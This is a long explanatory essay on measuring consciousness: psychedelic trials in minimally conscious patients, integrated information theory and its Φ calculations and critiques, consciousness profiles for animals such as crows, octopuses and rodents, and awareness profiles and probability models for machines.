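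The wording of the answers also makes the questionnaire unsuitable for ranking states against normal waking. The lowest score on every scale is zero, which means "not more than usual", so a person whose imagination became duller gets the same score as one whose imagination didn't change. People also differ in what is usual for them. Someone who often sees vivid images with her eyes closed may give a lower rating than someone who never does, even if the drug gave them identical experiences.

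People fill in the questionnaire from memory. In Farnes and colleagues' study, they did so 45 to 60 minutes after the ketamine stopped. Timing may also explain why, in the 2017 results, people with larger rises in complexity tended to report stronger experiences overall under psilocybin and ketamine, but not under LSD. The LSD group had their brain scans about four hours after taking the drug, and later answered questions about the peak, which had come an hour or two before the scan.

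### Giving psychedelics to unresponsive patients

The meaning of a higher complexity score could matter a great deal to patients with brain injuries. Scott and Carhart-Harris reasoned in 2019 that because these patients have unusually low complexity and psychedelics raise it, psilocybin might make them more aware. They proposed trying it in vegetative and minimally conscious patients, perhaps after testing whether it raises complexity and responsiveness in sedated volunteers. They said that if complexity rose but awareness did not, the result would negate their hypothesis and cast doubt on the link between the two.

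In his 2026 review, Carhart-Harris describes the only case published so far. A middle-aged woman in a minimally conscious state received magic mushrooms in an uncontrolled experiment. Her brain activity became more complex over the period when a healthy person would feel the drug, and she lifted both legs, which nobody had seen her do before. But she did not improve on standard assessments of consciousness, then or soon afterwards. Carhart-Harris reports that studies of ketamine and psilocybin for such patients are under way.

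At face value, this is the kind of result that Scott and Carhart-Harris said would count against their proposal. Carhart-Harris now suggests, using Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness, that the drug may have enriched the woman's experience without giving her more access to it for reasoning or action. That is possible, since bedside tests do miss some conscious patients. But if a rise in complexity counts as richer experience whatever the patient does, no bedside result could show that the treatment had failed. One patient with no placebo is too little evidence to decide either way.

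The results from healthy volunteers give some reason to expect little benefit. If PCI is the better guide to whether a brain can support consciousness, a drug that doesn't change PCI may only make an injured brain's activity noisier. But injured brains might respond differently, so a trial should measure both kinds of complexity. It should also include the brain tests of whether patients can follow commands, because success on those would be hard to explain as noise.

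These patients can't consent, and Scott and Carhart-Harris argue that research on them is acceptable only if the likely benefits are in proportion to the risks. A patient might become aware enough to understand how badly injured she is, or she might have a frightening drug experience, which they think is unlikely with careful preparation and familiar carers nearby. If Carhart-Harris is right that the drug can enrich experience without restoring access to it, a patient could go through either and be unable to tell anyone.

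## Integrated information and the grid that scores too high

Researchers who score brain activity for complexity need separate evidence that the score is related to consciousness. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, includes that connection by equating the amount of consciousness in a system with a quantity called integrated information, or Φ (phi). If the theory is right, consciousness has a formula and a unit. Páleník observes that no other major theory gives a quantity of consciousness such a prominent place.

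### From axioms to physical requirements

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, including Tononi, set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022). They start from experience rather than the brain. They look for properties that every conceivable experience has, which they call axioms, and turn each into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. Their example is someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and her own body.

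| Axiom | What is true of every experience | What the physical system must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is something it is like | Its units affect things, and things affect them |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the person who has it | Its units affect one another |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | Its present state has a specific cause and a specific effect |
| Integration | It is one whole, not a left half and a right half | Cutting it into parts always changes its causes and effects |
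| Exclusion | It has definite borders: the wall in front but not the wall behind | One definite set of units has the experience, not a slightly larger or smaller set |
| Composition | It has parts that relate to one another, such as a body on a bed | Groups of units have their own causes and effects, which overlap |

This is the opposite of a cluster view, because every conscious state must have all six properties. Albantakis and colleagues leave out mood and the senses of time and self, since people can conceive of experiences without them and sometimes have such experiences through meditation or drugs.

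Barrett and colleagues think the exclusion axiom is a reasonable assumption but not something we can see by introspection. The step from the axioms to physical requirements is also an inference rather than a proof, and the formulas have changed over the theory's four main versions.

### Two units that copy each other

A toy case shows what "integrated" means. It uses a simple whole-minus-parts measure, which is a stand-in for the theory's own formula.

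Suppose that a system has two units, A and B, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every tick, they swap values. We treat the four possible states as equally likely. If we know the present state of both units, we know exactly which state comes next, which is 2 bits of information. But if we know only A's present value, we can't predict anything about its next value, because that depends on B. The same is true of B.

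In a second system, each unit copies itself. The present state of the whole again gives us 2 bits about the next state, but now A alone gives us 1 bit about its own future, and so does B. The score is the information in the whole minus the information in the parts:

| System | Whole | A alone | B alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units copy each other | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Units copy themselves | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

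The second system is really two separate systems side by side. If we split the first, we lose everything we know about its future.

If both units in the first system start at 0, each copies the other's 0 and nothing ever changes. The score is still 2, because it depends on what the units would do from each of the four states, not on what they are doing.

### From small φ to large Φ

The theory's own calculation takes more steps:

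1. Take any set of units and find the specific cause and effect that its present state has within the set.
2. Cut the set into parts by replacing some of the connections with random noise, and see how far this lowers the probability of that cause and effect. Try every possible cut and use the one that makes the least difference for its size. The result is φ<sub>s</sub>, the integrated information of the system.
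3. Compare overlapping sets. The one with the highest φ<sub>s</sub> is called a complex, and it is conscious, while the sets that overlap with it are not.
4. Inside the complex, find every group of units whose cause and effect its parts can't account for. Each of these is a *distinction*.
5. Find the *relations*, where distinctions overlap on the same units in the same states.
6. Give each distinction and relation its own φ, and add them all up. The total is Φ.

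For the effect of a distinction, the formula is

φ = *p* log₂(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is the probability of the effect and *q* is its probability after the cut. If a group makes an effect certain and the cut lowers its probability to a quarter, φ is 2. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, φ is 1.6. There is a similar value for the cause, and the smaller of the two counts.

The third step can leave out units that seem to belong. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, three connected units together have a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.13, but two of them alone have 0.17, so only those two form the complex.

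Distinctions and relations together make up the *cause–effect structure*. According to the theory, the shape of this structure is the quality of the experience, and Φ is the amount of experience. Barrett and colleagues credit the theory with explaining why visual space feels the way it does. In a grid of connected units, the groups that qualify as distinctions are patches of neighbouring units. These patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions we can pick out when we look at a blank surface.

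The Φ of six units depends heavily on how they are connected. In a loop where each unit copies the one before it, only single units are distinctions, and Φ is 7.65. In a more varied lattice, 24 groups are distinctions, with more than 600,000 relations among them, and Φ is 6,747. The numbers grow quickly because any collection of distinctions might form a relation. Six units have 63 possible distinctions and therefore about nine billion billion possible relations.

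Unlike most scores used in hospitals and laboratories, Φ has a unit, the ibit, and a fixed rule for combining its parts. By this rule, the lattice has about 880 times as much consciousness as the loop. Experiments with balances support the law relating mass, volume and density, but nobody has a comparable way to check the rule's assumption that a relation adds as much to an experience as a distinction with the same φ.

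We can't check Φ against behaviour. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small machines that all count to eight and pass through the same sequence of overall states, but the first has a Φ of 21.01, the second has a Φ of 3.64, and the third splits into two tiny complexes.

### The decoder and the grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) that Φ can be enormous in things that nobody thinks are conscious. He described a machine that multiplies a long list of numbers by a fixed table, much as a DVD player does to correct errors. Each part of the output depends heavily on each part of the input, so every way of dividing the machine cuts off a lot of information.

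Aaronson used an older formula for Φ. To calculate it, you randomise one part of the system, count how many bits of uncertainty this causes in the next state of the other part, then do the same in reverse and add the two counts. For our two-unit systems, this again gives 2 and 0. For the machine, it gives half of all the information the machine holds. Aaronson calculated that a machine holding about 100 trillion numbers would have a higher Φ than any plausible value for a human brain. He argued that simple logic gates, each connected to only a few others, could produce a similar result.

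In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson quotes at length from Tononi's 14-page reply. Tononi accepted that such a network would be conscious and added that even a simpler one would be, such as a flat square grid of XOR gates, each connected to its neighbours. An XOR gate outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

A straight cut down the middle of a grid of 100 by 100 gates crosses about 100 connections, and in a grid of 200 by 200 it crosses about 200. So Φ grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, without limit. In a single row of gates, a cut crosses one connection however long the row is, so Φ stays tiny.

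Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, points out that if every XOR gate in the grid starts at 0, they all stay at 0, but the grid's Φ still grows with the square root of its size on Aaronson's simplified formula. The reason is the same as for our two units at 0.

### Whether to trust the theory over common sense

Tononi answered that common sense has often been wrong, as when people thought the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replied that if a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, we would throw away the thermometer. We know what "hot" means partly from clear cases such as boiling water, and what "conscious" means partly from clear cases such as ourselves and rocks.

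The history of thermometers supports Aaronson up to a point. Investigators trusted thermoscopes over touch only after the two had agreed in easy cases. But the grid may not be an easy case. We can feel that boiling water is hot, whereas our main reason for thinking the grid is unconscious is that it does nothing intelligent, and Tononi denies that consciousness depends on what a system does.

Tononi also argued that the theory explains why losing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, even though the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex only 16 billion. According to the theory, this is because the cerebellum's basic modules have few connections with one another. Aaronson asked how we know that the cerebellum isn't conscious separately from the rest of the brain. He said that if we can take its lack of consciousness as established, we can surely do the same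 for the grid.

This seems right. A patient who has lost her cerebellum can tell us she is still conscious, but that shows only that *her* consciousness didn't depend on it. To rule out a separate consciousness in the cerebellum, we have to rely on the kind of judgement Tononi asks us to set aside for the grid.

Tononi's remaining argument was that staring at a blank screen is a richer experience than it seems. We are aware of a huge number of places, each to the left or right of others and nearer or further away. He thinks something physical must create these relations, and that a grid is well suited to creating them whether its gates are on or off. Aaronson objected that it may feel like something to see a wall without feeling like anything to be one. He also asked why a row of gates should score so low, when a rope looks just as orderly as a wall.

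### A ring that never changes

Aaronson and Pruss used simplified formulas, but the current formula doesn't give simple systems low scores either. Mayeux (2026) proved this in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, and a computer checked every step of the proof.

Mayeux's system is a ring of units. Each unit looks at itself and the next two units clockwise, and turns on if an odd number of the three are on. If all the units are on, each one sees three that are on, so it stays on and nothing ever changes. Mayeux considered rings of *N* units, where *N* is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3. The whole ring has a φ<sub>s</sub> above 4, while every smaller set of its units has less than 4, so the ring is a complex and therefore conscious according to the theory. With all units on,

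Φ ≥ 2<sup>⌊*N*²/8⌋</sup> / (2*N* × 2<sup>*N*</sup>) − 1,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. This gives the following minimum values:

| Units in the ring | Φ is at least |
|---|---|
| 13 | 8.8 |
| 16 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 27 million |
| 40 | 1.8 × 10<sup>46</sup> |

A ring is a row with its ends joined, so a rope-like system can now score extremely high too. This answers Aaronson's question about the rope but strengthens his main objection.

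A very simple ring can have an astronomical Φ, which also weakens one use that the theory's defenders hoped to make of the measure. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023) showed in *Upper bounds for integrated information* that the maximum possible Φ grows faster than exponentially with the number of units. They expect a "hyper-astronomical" gap between dense lattices like those at the back of the cortex and systems such as the cerebellum or a computer, and they hope to use this gap as a guide to where consciousness occurs in nature.

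Mayeux's result shows that Φ has no upper limit even in an idle ring, and that a 40-unit ring has vastly more Φ than the six-unit lattice that Albantakis and colleagues use to illustrate a high value. A defender can fairly reply that a brain's Φ might be far larger still, so the result doesn't show that anyone could build a ring more conscious than a person. If the brain's Φ came anywhere near the theoretical maximum, a ring would need more units than there are atoms in the observable universe to match it.

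### What ten times as much would mean

In Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, the philosopher Adam Pautz has a different worry, which is that he doesn't clearly grasp what the theory is a theory of. If a grid has ten times the Φ of your brain when you are wide awake, the theory implies that the grid has ten times as much consciousness as you do. But it is unclear what having that much would be like. We would have some idea of what it meant for an experience to be ten times as loud or as painful, but Φ doesn't measure loudness or pain.

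Albantakis and colleagues describe Φ as the amount of "intrinsic content", which suggests that it measures how much there is in an experience. In Lee's comparison, Φ would measure how much furniture is in the room and how it is arranged, but not how bright the light is.

We also can't explain the ratio by joining systems together, as we can for rods. Two unconnected rings of 20 units don't make one subject with twice the Φ, since each ring is its own complex. If we rewire them into a single ring of 40, the guaranteed minimum Φ rises from 27 million to 1.8 × 10<sup>46</sup>. The φ values inside one complex do add up, but that is because the theory defines Φ as their sum.

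### High Φ without much consciousness

In 2026 Barrett and colleagues, who include Anil Seth, replied to the grid objection by denying that a high Φ means more consciousness. They recommend replacing Φ with several quantities, in keeping with the multidimensional account of global states:

- the average of Φ over a period, as a measure of intensity
- how much the cause–effect structure varies over that period
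- how complex the structure is

An idle grid would have a high average Φ, but zero variation and minimal complexity. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it would have only a minimal form of consciousness, however large it was, for two reasons. First, while it stayed idle, its only experience would be an unchanging one that occurred when it was first assembled. Second, that experience would be of empty space, with no objects or sense of time.

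Neither reason fits easily with the theory as Tononi's group presents it. Albantakis and colleagues equate an experience with a system's cause–effect structure in its current state. An idle grid has the same structure in its second minute as in its first, so it should have the same experience. Albantakis and colleagues also say that a system in which nothing changes may be "dynamically 'dead'" but still have an experience, such as the "pure presence" that some meditators describe. Tononi also called the empty space remarkably rich, whereas Barrett and colleagues call it minimal.

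The reply also depends on the system being idle, but Aaronson's original machine can keep calculating indefinitely by taking each output as its next input. Its structure might still lack complexity, but Barrett and colleagues don't say how to measure that.

Variation over time is an odd thing to count towards consciousness. A woman with an unchanging pain would score lower on it than one whose pain came and went, but she doesn't seem any less conscious.

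Reporting three quantities also brings back the problem of combining them. A large enough idle grid would score higher than a person on average Φ and lower on the other two. To conclude that it is barely conscious overall, we have to give average Φ very little weight, and the theory includes no rule for setting that weight. If average Φ measures intensity, the grid's experience of empty space would be more intense than anything a person has ever felt.

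So the reply saves much of the theory by giving up its single quantity. One could still use φ<sub>s</sub> to find out which systems are conscious, and the cause–effect structure to describe what their experiences are like. Barrett and colleagues accept most of this. They write that it isn't well defined what aspect of experience Φ captures, and that grids with a high Φ cast doubt only on its usefulness. They also doubt that any set of quantities from the theory could cover the sense of self, awareness of one's own thoughts, or the capacity to suffer.

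The grid would still have some experience, which many people will find hard to believe. As Barrett and colleagues say, this is a lesser problem than unlimited consciousness. But it still conflicts with Aaronson's claim that the grid isn't conscious at all.

### Why a brain has no Φ

Even someone who accepts Φ as the amount of consciousness can't use it to compare a patient with her doctor. Calculating Φ is slow because the number of ways to divide a system grows very quickly with its size. A system of 300 units can be cut in two in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. Mayeux puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about a dozen units. Barrett and colleagues argue that the problem is deeper, because the formula doesn't define a value for a real brain.

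One reason is that the formula requires the probability of each possible next state given only the present state, and neurons have a kind of memory. A neuron that has just fired is briefly harder to fire again. If we record only which neurons are firing in this millisecond, two brains could match and still have different futures, because different neurons fired in the millisecond before. The recorded state therefore doesn't determine the probabilities the formula needs. Researchers have tried treating every possible history as equally likely, but for some systems the result never settles on a value as they include longer histories.

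The formula also treats all possible states as equally likely, which works for units that are either on or off. A neuron's membrane voltage, however, varies continuously and has no exact upper or lower limit, and no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite range. We could sort voltages into a fixed number of bands, but nobody knows whether the results would stay finite as the bands got narrower.

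Φ also depends on the units we choose. We could describe a brain as a system of particles, neurons or whole regions, and as changing every nanosecond or every tenth of a second. Albantakis and colleagues note that we could also describe a neuron as having 2, 4 or 256 states, depending on how finely we count its spikes. Mørch explains in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* that, under an earlier version of the theory, a brain described as neurons should have a much higher Φ than the same brain described as subatomic particles.

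The theory's principled answer is to use the description that gives the highest integrated information. But this requires searching every possible description, and Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has investigated how to do that. The problem of memory also applies here, because if the formula gives no value for even one description, we can't say which has the highest.

Barrett and colleagues suggest rewriting the theory to depend only on a system's present arrangement, or to apply to continuous fields such as the brain's electromagnetic field. Either would be a major change. They take no view on whether a working version is possible.

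### Stand-ins that disagree

To test the theory on brains, researchers therefore measure something else, such as PCI. In work from Tononi's group, Albantakis and colleagues call such measures a "crude approximation of Φ", while Zaeemzadeh and Tononi call them "crude proxies" of φ<sub>s</sub>, which is a different quantity.

Barrett and colleagues insist on calling PCI a "proxy" for Φ rather than an approximation. We can approximate a quantity only if it is well defined and we can say how large the error could be. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's, for instance, because physicists can calculate the furthest a rocket could stray from the path Newton's theory predicts. Since a brain has no defined Φ, nobody can say how far PCI is from it. Other researchers have related PCI to an older version of Φ in small systems of logic gates, but those systems lack the features that make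 Φ undefined for brains.

A measurement can approximate one quantity and be a proxy for another. Researchers can estimate how well one EEG signal predicts another, and the estimate gets closer to the true value as they collect more data. But the estimate is only a proxy for how much information flows between the two brain areas underneath, because no exact formula connects the EEG to what the neurons are doing.

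Researchers' choice of proxy matters. In 2019 Pedro Mediano, Anil Seth and Adam Barrett compared several candidate measures of integrated information on simple simulated systems. They reported that the measures behaved very differently, and that the same change to a system often raised some and lowered others.

If a change raises one measure of integrated information and lowers another, the two can't both be tracking the amount of it. Alcohol and mercury thermometers both rose when someone heated the water, but researchers who compare measures of integrated information can't always agree on which of two systems has more, and they have no agreed fixed points to settle the question.

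### Strong and weak versions

Some of the theory's sympathisers now distinguish two versions. According to the strong version, an experience *is* a cause–effect structure, in any physical system. According to the weak version, measures of integration and complexity are useful correlates of consciousness in particular settings, such as human brains under anaesthesia. The PCI results support both versions equally well.

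The weak version avoids most of the problems above. It doesn't imply that a grid of logic gates is conscious, and it doesn't need a value of Φ for the brain. Páleník thinks it also fits better with the view that consciousness has several dimensions, since researchers could find different correlates for different dimensions. But it no longer gives an amount of consciousness in ibits.

Tononi and his colleagues still defend the strong version. One objection in the 2025 article *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* is that the theory implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere. Tononi and his colleagues replied the same year in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, whose subtitle describes the dispute as a clash of two paradigms.

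Barrett and colleagues defended the theory against the charge of panpsychism in 2026. They accept that it implies that conscious systems fill all of space, but point out that nearly all of these systems would have almost no content. They suggest calling these "proto-consciousness" and keeping the word "consciousness" for structures above a certain level of complexity. The new name might make the view sound less strange, but the theory would still attribute some form of experience to these systems.

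Experiments could test parts of the strong version without calculating Φ. A large study published in 2025 tested the theory's predictions about where in the brain consciousness arises and how the relevant areas interact, but it did not measure integrated information, even by proxy.

The idle grid scores high because, according to the theory, units can contribute to an experience while they are doing nothing. A planned experiment concerns this claim, which Albantakis and colleagues illustrate with a system of five units. Its Φ is 10.79 when one of the units is on, and somewhat higher when that unit is off but still able to turn on. If they disable the unit while it is off, so that it can never turn on, Φ falls to 3.31. The theory therefore predicts that disabling silent neurons in the right part of the brain would change what a person experiences.

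If disabling such neurons made no difference, there would be much less reason to think that an idle grid experiences anything. But the experiment will be hard to interpret because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, neurons always have some background activity, which disabling them would also remove.

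## Profiles in place of scores for animals and machines

Nobody can calculate Φ for a living brain. If we could, we could put an octopus, a crow and a robot on one scale. Doctors and psychologists designed most of the other measures for people. An octopus can't, for example, rate how clearly it saw a triangle or squeeze a doctor's hand when asked.

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, recommend giving up the single scale. They write that the question whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense", because a scale that ranked the two would have to ignore important differences between them. They would instead give each species a *consciousness profile*, with a separate position on each of five dimensions:

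- Perceptual richness: how much detail the animal consciously perceives. This has to be judged one sense at a time, since elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed experiences of sight.
- Evaluative richness: how many things can feel good or bad to the animal at once, and how finely it distinguishes between them.
- Unity: how far its experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view.
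- Temporality: whether its experience flows continuously, and whether it can relive the past and imagine the future.
- Selfhood: how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world.

Veit (2023), who builds on this framework, thinks that researchers could in principle measure each of the five in its own right.

The tests can't rely on speech. To study evaluative richness, experimenters let rats enter a cold chamber to drink sugar solution. The rats put up with lower temperatures for sweeter drinks, so they seem to weigh taste and cold against each other on a common scale. To study unity, experimenters trained pigeons to respond to an image shown to one eye, then showed the image to the other eye. The pigeons transferred what they had learned if the image was low and in front of them, where they peck, but nearly all failed if it was higher or to the side.

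Experimenters also need a way to tell conscious perception from something like blindsight. One candidate test is trace conditioning, in which a tone is followed, after a pause, by a puff of air in the eye. Evidence suggests that people learn to connect the two only if they are conscious of the tone, the puff and the gap between them. An animal that learns the connection may therefore have heard the tone consciously, though Birch and colleagues don't regard this as conclusive.

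### A crow and an octopus

Birch and colleagues review the evidence for corvids (including crows, jays and magpies) and cephalopods (including octopuses and cuttlefish). This table covers only crows and octopuses. A blank cell means the review has no firm evidence on that animal.

| Dimension | Crow | Octopus |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | New Caledonian crows make and use tools with the help of overlapping views from their two eyes | Octopuses have chemical sensors on their suckers and probably taste what they touch |
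| Evaluative richness | Crows that see a model of a dead crow call their neighbours to the scene | Octopuses push plastic bottles away with jets of water, and do it again when the current brings them back |
| Unity | New Caledonian crows prefer one foot for tool work, but it is unclear what this means for experience | Each arm has its own mechanism for not interfering with the other arms |
| Temporality | Blank; the best evidence is from scrub-jays and ravens | Blank; the evidence is from cuttlefish |
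| Selfhood | Blank; magpies have passed a mirror test | Blank; some octopuses mimic other animals, which may require some grasp of how they look |

Scrub-jays that had learned they would always get breakfast in one room and never in another stored food in the room without breakfast. Cuttlefish ate less crab when they expected shrimp later. Magpies have reportedly passed the mirror test, in which an animal has to use a mirror to notice a mark on its own body. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish, has reportedly passed it too, though that result is more controversial.

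Filling in a crow's profile with results from jays and magpies could describe a bird that doesn't exist. If one species plans well but can't recognise itself, and the reverse is true of another, a profile of the whole family would show high scores for both abilities, even though neither species has both. This is one reason to treat existing profiles as tentative. Birch and colleagues profiled elephants, corvids and cephalopods on a scale from 0 to 5, but described the profiles as conjectures.

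Neither animal comes out ahead, even on the filled rows. Corvids see colour and ultraviolet light. Cephalopods are colour-blind, but they can detect the polarisation of light, and octopuses probably taste with their arms. It is hard to see what would make either kind of perception richer overall. No one knows how to weigh an octopus's play with bottles against a crow's response to a dead crow, either.

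Unity raises a more basic difficulty. Birds have no structure like the thick bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of a mammal's brain, and an octopus's arms work partly independently of its brain. Birch and colleagues tentatively suggest that experience is more unified in birds than in cephalopods. They also ask whether an octopus could have two points of view, or even nine. If it did, a single profile for the animal would combine the experiences of more than one subject.

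### Ten dimensions and two questions

Dung and Newen (2023), in *Profiles of animal consciousness*, think that Birch and colleagues conflate two questions: whether an animal is conscious at all, and what its experience is like if it is. A test that helps answer one may not help much with the other. If a bird can learn to tell two very similar shades of green apart, its conscious vision is probably detailed, assuming it has any, but the result is poor evidence that it does. Trace conditioning is better evidence of consciousness but gives little idea of what the animal's experience is like.

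Birch and colleagues want a few broad dimensions that are conceptually distinct and that experimenters can study, and they expect later work to divide them further. Dung and Newen instead start from human consciousness and look for every important feature that could vary separately from the rest. They keep both kinds of richness and rearrange unity, temporality and selfhood into unity of the world and unity of the self. The other six of their ten dimensions are the intensity of feelings, the sense of controlling one's actions, the sense of owning one's body, reasoning, learning and abstraction.

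They score animals from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) after reviewing published experiments. Each kind of unity gets two scores, one for a single moment and one for longer periods, so the ten dimensions produce twelve scores:

| Dimension | Primates | Rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative richness | 3 | 3 |
| Intensity of feeling | 0 | 0 |
| Unity of the world, at a moment | 3 | 2 |
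| Unity of the world, over time | 3 | 2 |
| Unity of the self, at a moment | 3 | 0 |
| Unity of the self, over time | 3 | 2 |
| Sense of control | 3 | 2 |
| Sense of owning the body | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 2 |
| Learning | 3 | 2 |
| Abstraction | 3 | 3 |

Rodents don't score higher than primates on any dimension, so the two can be ranked without weighting the dimensions, as in a partial order. Dung and Newen conclude that, if this pattern holds up in further research, primates have a "higher level" of consciousness than rodents in a meaningful sense.

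That conclusion depends on what the zeros mean. Dung and Newen start every score at 0 and raise it as they find evidence, so a 0 doesn't show that an animal lacks the property. Every species gets 0 for intensity of feeling because nobody knows how to compare it between species. Rodents get 0 for unity of the self at a moment because they haven't passed the mirror test and Dung and Newen knew of no relevant evidence of bodily awareness. Primates lose a point for body ownership because there is only weak evidence that they experience the rubber-hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. The scores therefore partly reflect what scientists have studied, and they have studied monkeys and apes a great deal.

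The ranking also depends on how finely we divide the dimensions. One test of unity over time is how fast a light can flicker before it looks steady. The limit is about 60 flashes a second for humans but 120 for the golden-mantled ground squirrel. If flicker had its own dimension, the squirrel would probably outscore most primates on it, and the neat ranking would disappear. Dung and Newen accept a similar point about dogs, which would probably outscore humans on smell if each sense had its own dimension.

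### Abilities without experience

A profile is supposed to describe what an animal's experience is like, but reasoning, learning and abstraction are abilities. Dung and Newen include them because they think consciousness makes complex forms of all three possible, though they add that the processes themselves need not be conscious. So a rat might score higher for reasoning without any difference in its experience, and that part of the profile seems closer to one of Sloman's subsets of capacities.

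Simple learning doesn't require a conscious brain. Rats with severed spinal cords can still learn associations between stimuli to the lower body, even though no signal from there reaches the brain. More impressive abilities can also be misleading. Researchers long treated binocular rivalry, in which perception switches between two images, as a strong sign of consciousness, but another team later produced it with flickering images that people couldn't consciously see.

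Dung and Newen concede that an animal could show many of their indicators without being conscious, but they reply that they don't rely on any single indicator. They divide the indicators into strong ones, such as signs of unity or body ownership, and weak ones, such as tool use. A few weak indicators give weak support for consciousness, many well-developed ones give intermediate support, and clear evidence of several strong ones is "compelling". This approach is reasonable for rats, whose brains and ancestry resemble ours enough that similar behaviour probably has similar causes, but it helps less with octopuses and even less with machines.

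### Profiles of machines

Dung and Newen say that their scheme can't be applied to machines as it stands, because a machine might do what a conscious animal does for completely different reasons. Two more recent proposals use dimensions of consciousness designed for machines from the start. In one, Evers and colleagues (2025) focus on a system's *awareness*, by which they mean its ability to pick out and respond to relevant changes in its surroundings, in itself and in others.

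Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, adopt a similar definition and set consciousness aside altogether. A machine is aware, in their sense, if it can reliably take in, store and use information to pursue a goal in varied conditions. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it can't adapt its response or combine temperature with other information. They suggest five dimensions:

- Spatial: finding its way, mapping a room, tracking an object.
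- Temporal: predicting what will happen and doing things in the right order.
- Bodily: monitoring its own physical state, for instance by noticing a fault.
- Metacognitive: judging how confident to be, or when to ask for help.
- Agentive: recognising what actions are possible and adjusting them to what others are doing.

Developers would use several tasks to score each ability, checking whether the machine succeeds consistently, copes with disruption and adapts to new conditions. The tasks would vary by machine, because the same tests wouldn't suit both an image classifier that detects tumours and a swarm of delivery robots.

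Meertens and colleagues refuse to give a total because machines are specialised, and a total would hide that a system can be excellent on one dimension and have almost nothing on another. They describe a supporting experiment with swarms of warehouse robots. The robots had information about either which quarter of the warehouse a box was in or its exact position, and could either detect a fault or diagnose it. The swarm with the most information of both kinds was not the most efficient, so adding up the two kinds of awareness would not have predicted which swarm performed best.

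Awareness profiles are a sensible way to describe machines, partly because they avoid claims about what machines feel. For the same reason, a high awareness profile isn't evidence of a rich inner life. Meertens and colleagues say we can call machines more or less aware "without conceptual friction", which seems true of one dimension at a time. But if one robot is better at navigation and another at noticing its own faults, we can't say which is more aware without deciding how much weight to give each ability.

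### How conscious, or how likely to be conscious

How likely an animal or machine is to be conscious is a separate question from how rich its experience would be, just as the chance of rain is separate from how heavy the rain would be. A desert might have a 2% chance of a downpour on a day when Glasgow has a 90% chance of drizzle. Similarly, we might be nearly certain that a mouse is conscious and think it unlikely that some future machine is, but also think that the machine's experience would be far richer than the mouse's if it had any.

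Many published numbers about machine consciousness are probabilities. Researchers often start with a list of indicators, features whose presence makes consciousness more likely. As Dung (2022) explains, people who study animals disagree about which indicators to use. Some look for certain kinds of learning, while those who study pain look for signs such as a preference for painkillers. For machines, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published indicator lists in 2023 and 2025. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) says that these lists depend on philosophical assumptions such as computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness.

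A machine with nine of the twelve indicators is not three-quarters conscious. It isn't 75% likely to be conscious either, because some indicators matter more than others and the whole list might rest on a false theory.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, try to deal with both problems. Their model has three layers:

- 206 *indicators*, which are relatively easy to check, such as whether a system keeps a separate representation of itself. Experts estimate how likely it is that a system has each one, except in obvious cases, such as whether it consists mostly of carbon compounds.
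- 20 *features*, which the indicators are evidence for, such as self-modelling, intelligence or similarity to living things.
- 13 *stances*, which are views about which features matter for consciousness and how much. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory. Others are informal, such as the view that a system is conscious if it seems like a person when you talk to it.

Each stance starts from a prior probability that the system is conscious, and the evidence then raises or lowers it. The size of the change depends on how much more or less likely the evidence would be if the system were conscious than if it weren't. In an invented example, two stances both start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. On the computational stance, the evidence is six times likelier if the machine is conscious, so the odds become 6 to 4, or 60%. On the biological stance, the same evidence is six times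 likelier if the machine is *not* conscious, largely because it isn't alive, so the odds become 1 to 24, or 4%.

Shiller and colleagues then average across the stances, giving more weight to those that a small group of experts found more plausible. The weights can matter more than anything we learn about the machine:

| Weight on the computational stance | Weight on the biological stance | Overall probability |
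|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 25% | 75% | 18% |

These weights are probabilities, unlike the weights in a composite score. Someone who gives the biological stance 25% thinks it has a one in four chance of being right, and she could learn that she was wrong to doubt it. But when we give perceptual richness a weight of 25% in a total score, there may be no fact that makes that weight right or wrong.

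Using real data, Shiller and colleagues found evidence against consciousness in language models from 2024, though it was not decisive. The evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, was much stronger. The evidence strongly favoured consciousness in chickens, and very strongly favoured it in humans. They urge particular caution about the exact probabilities. Language models have become far more capable since 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

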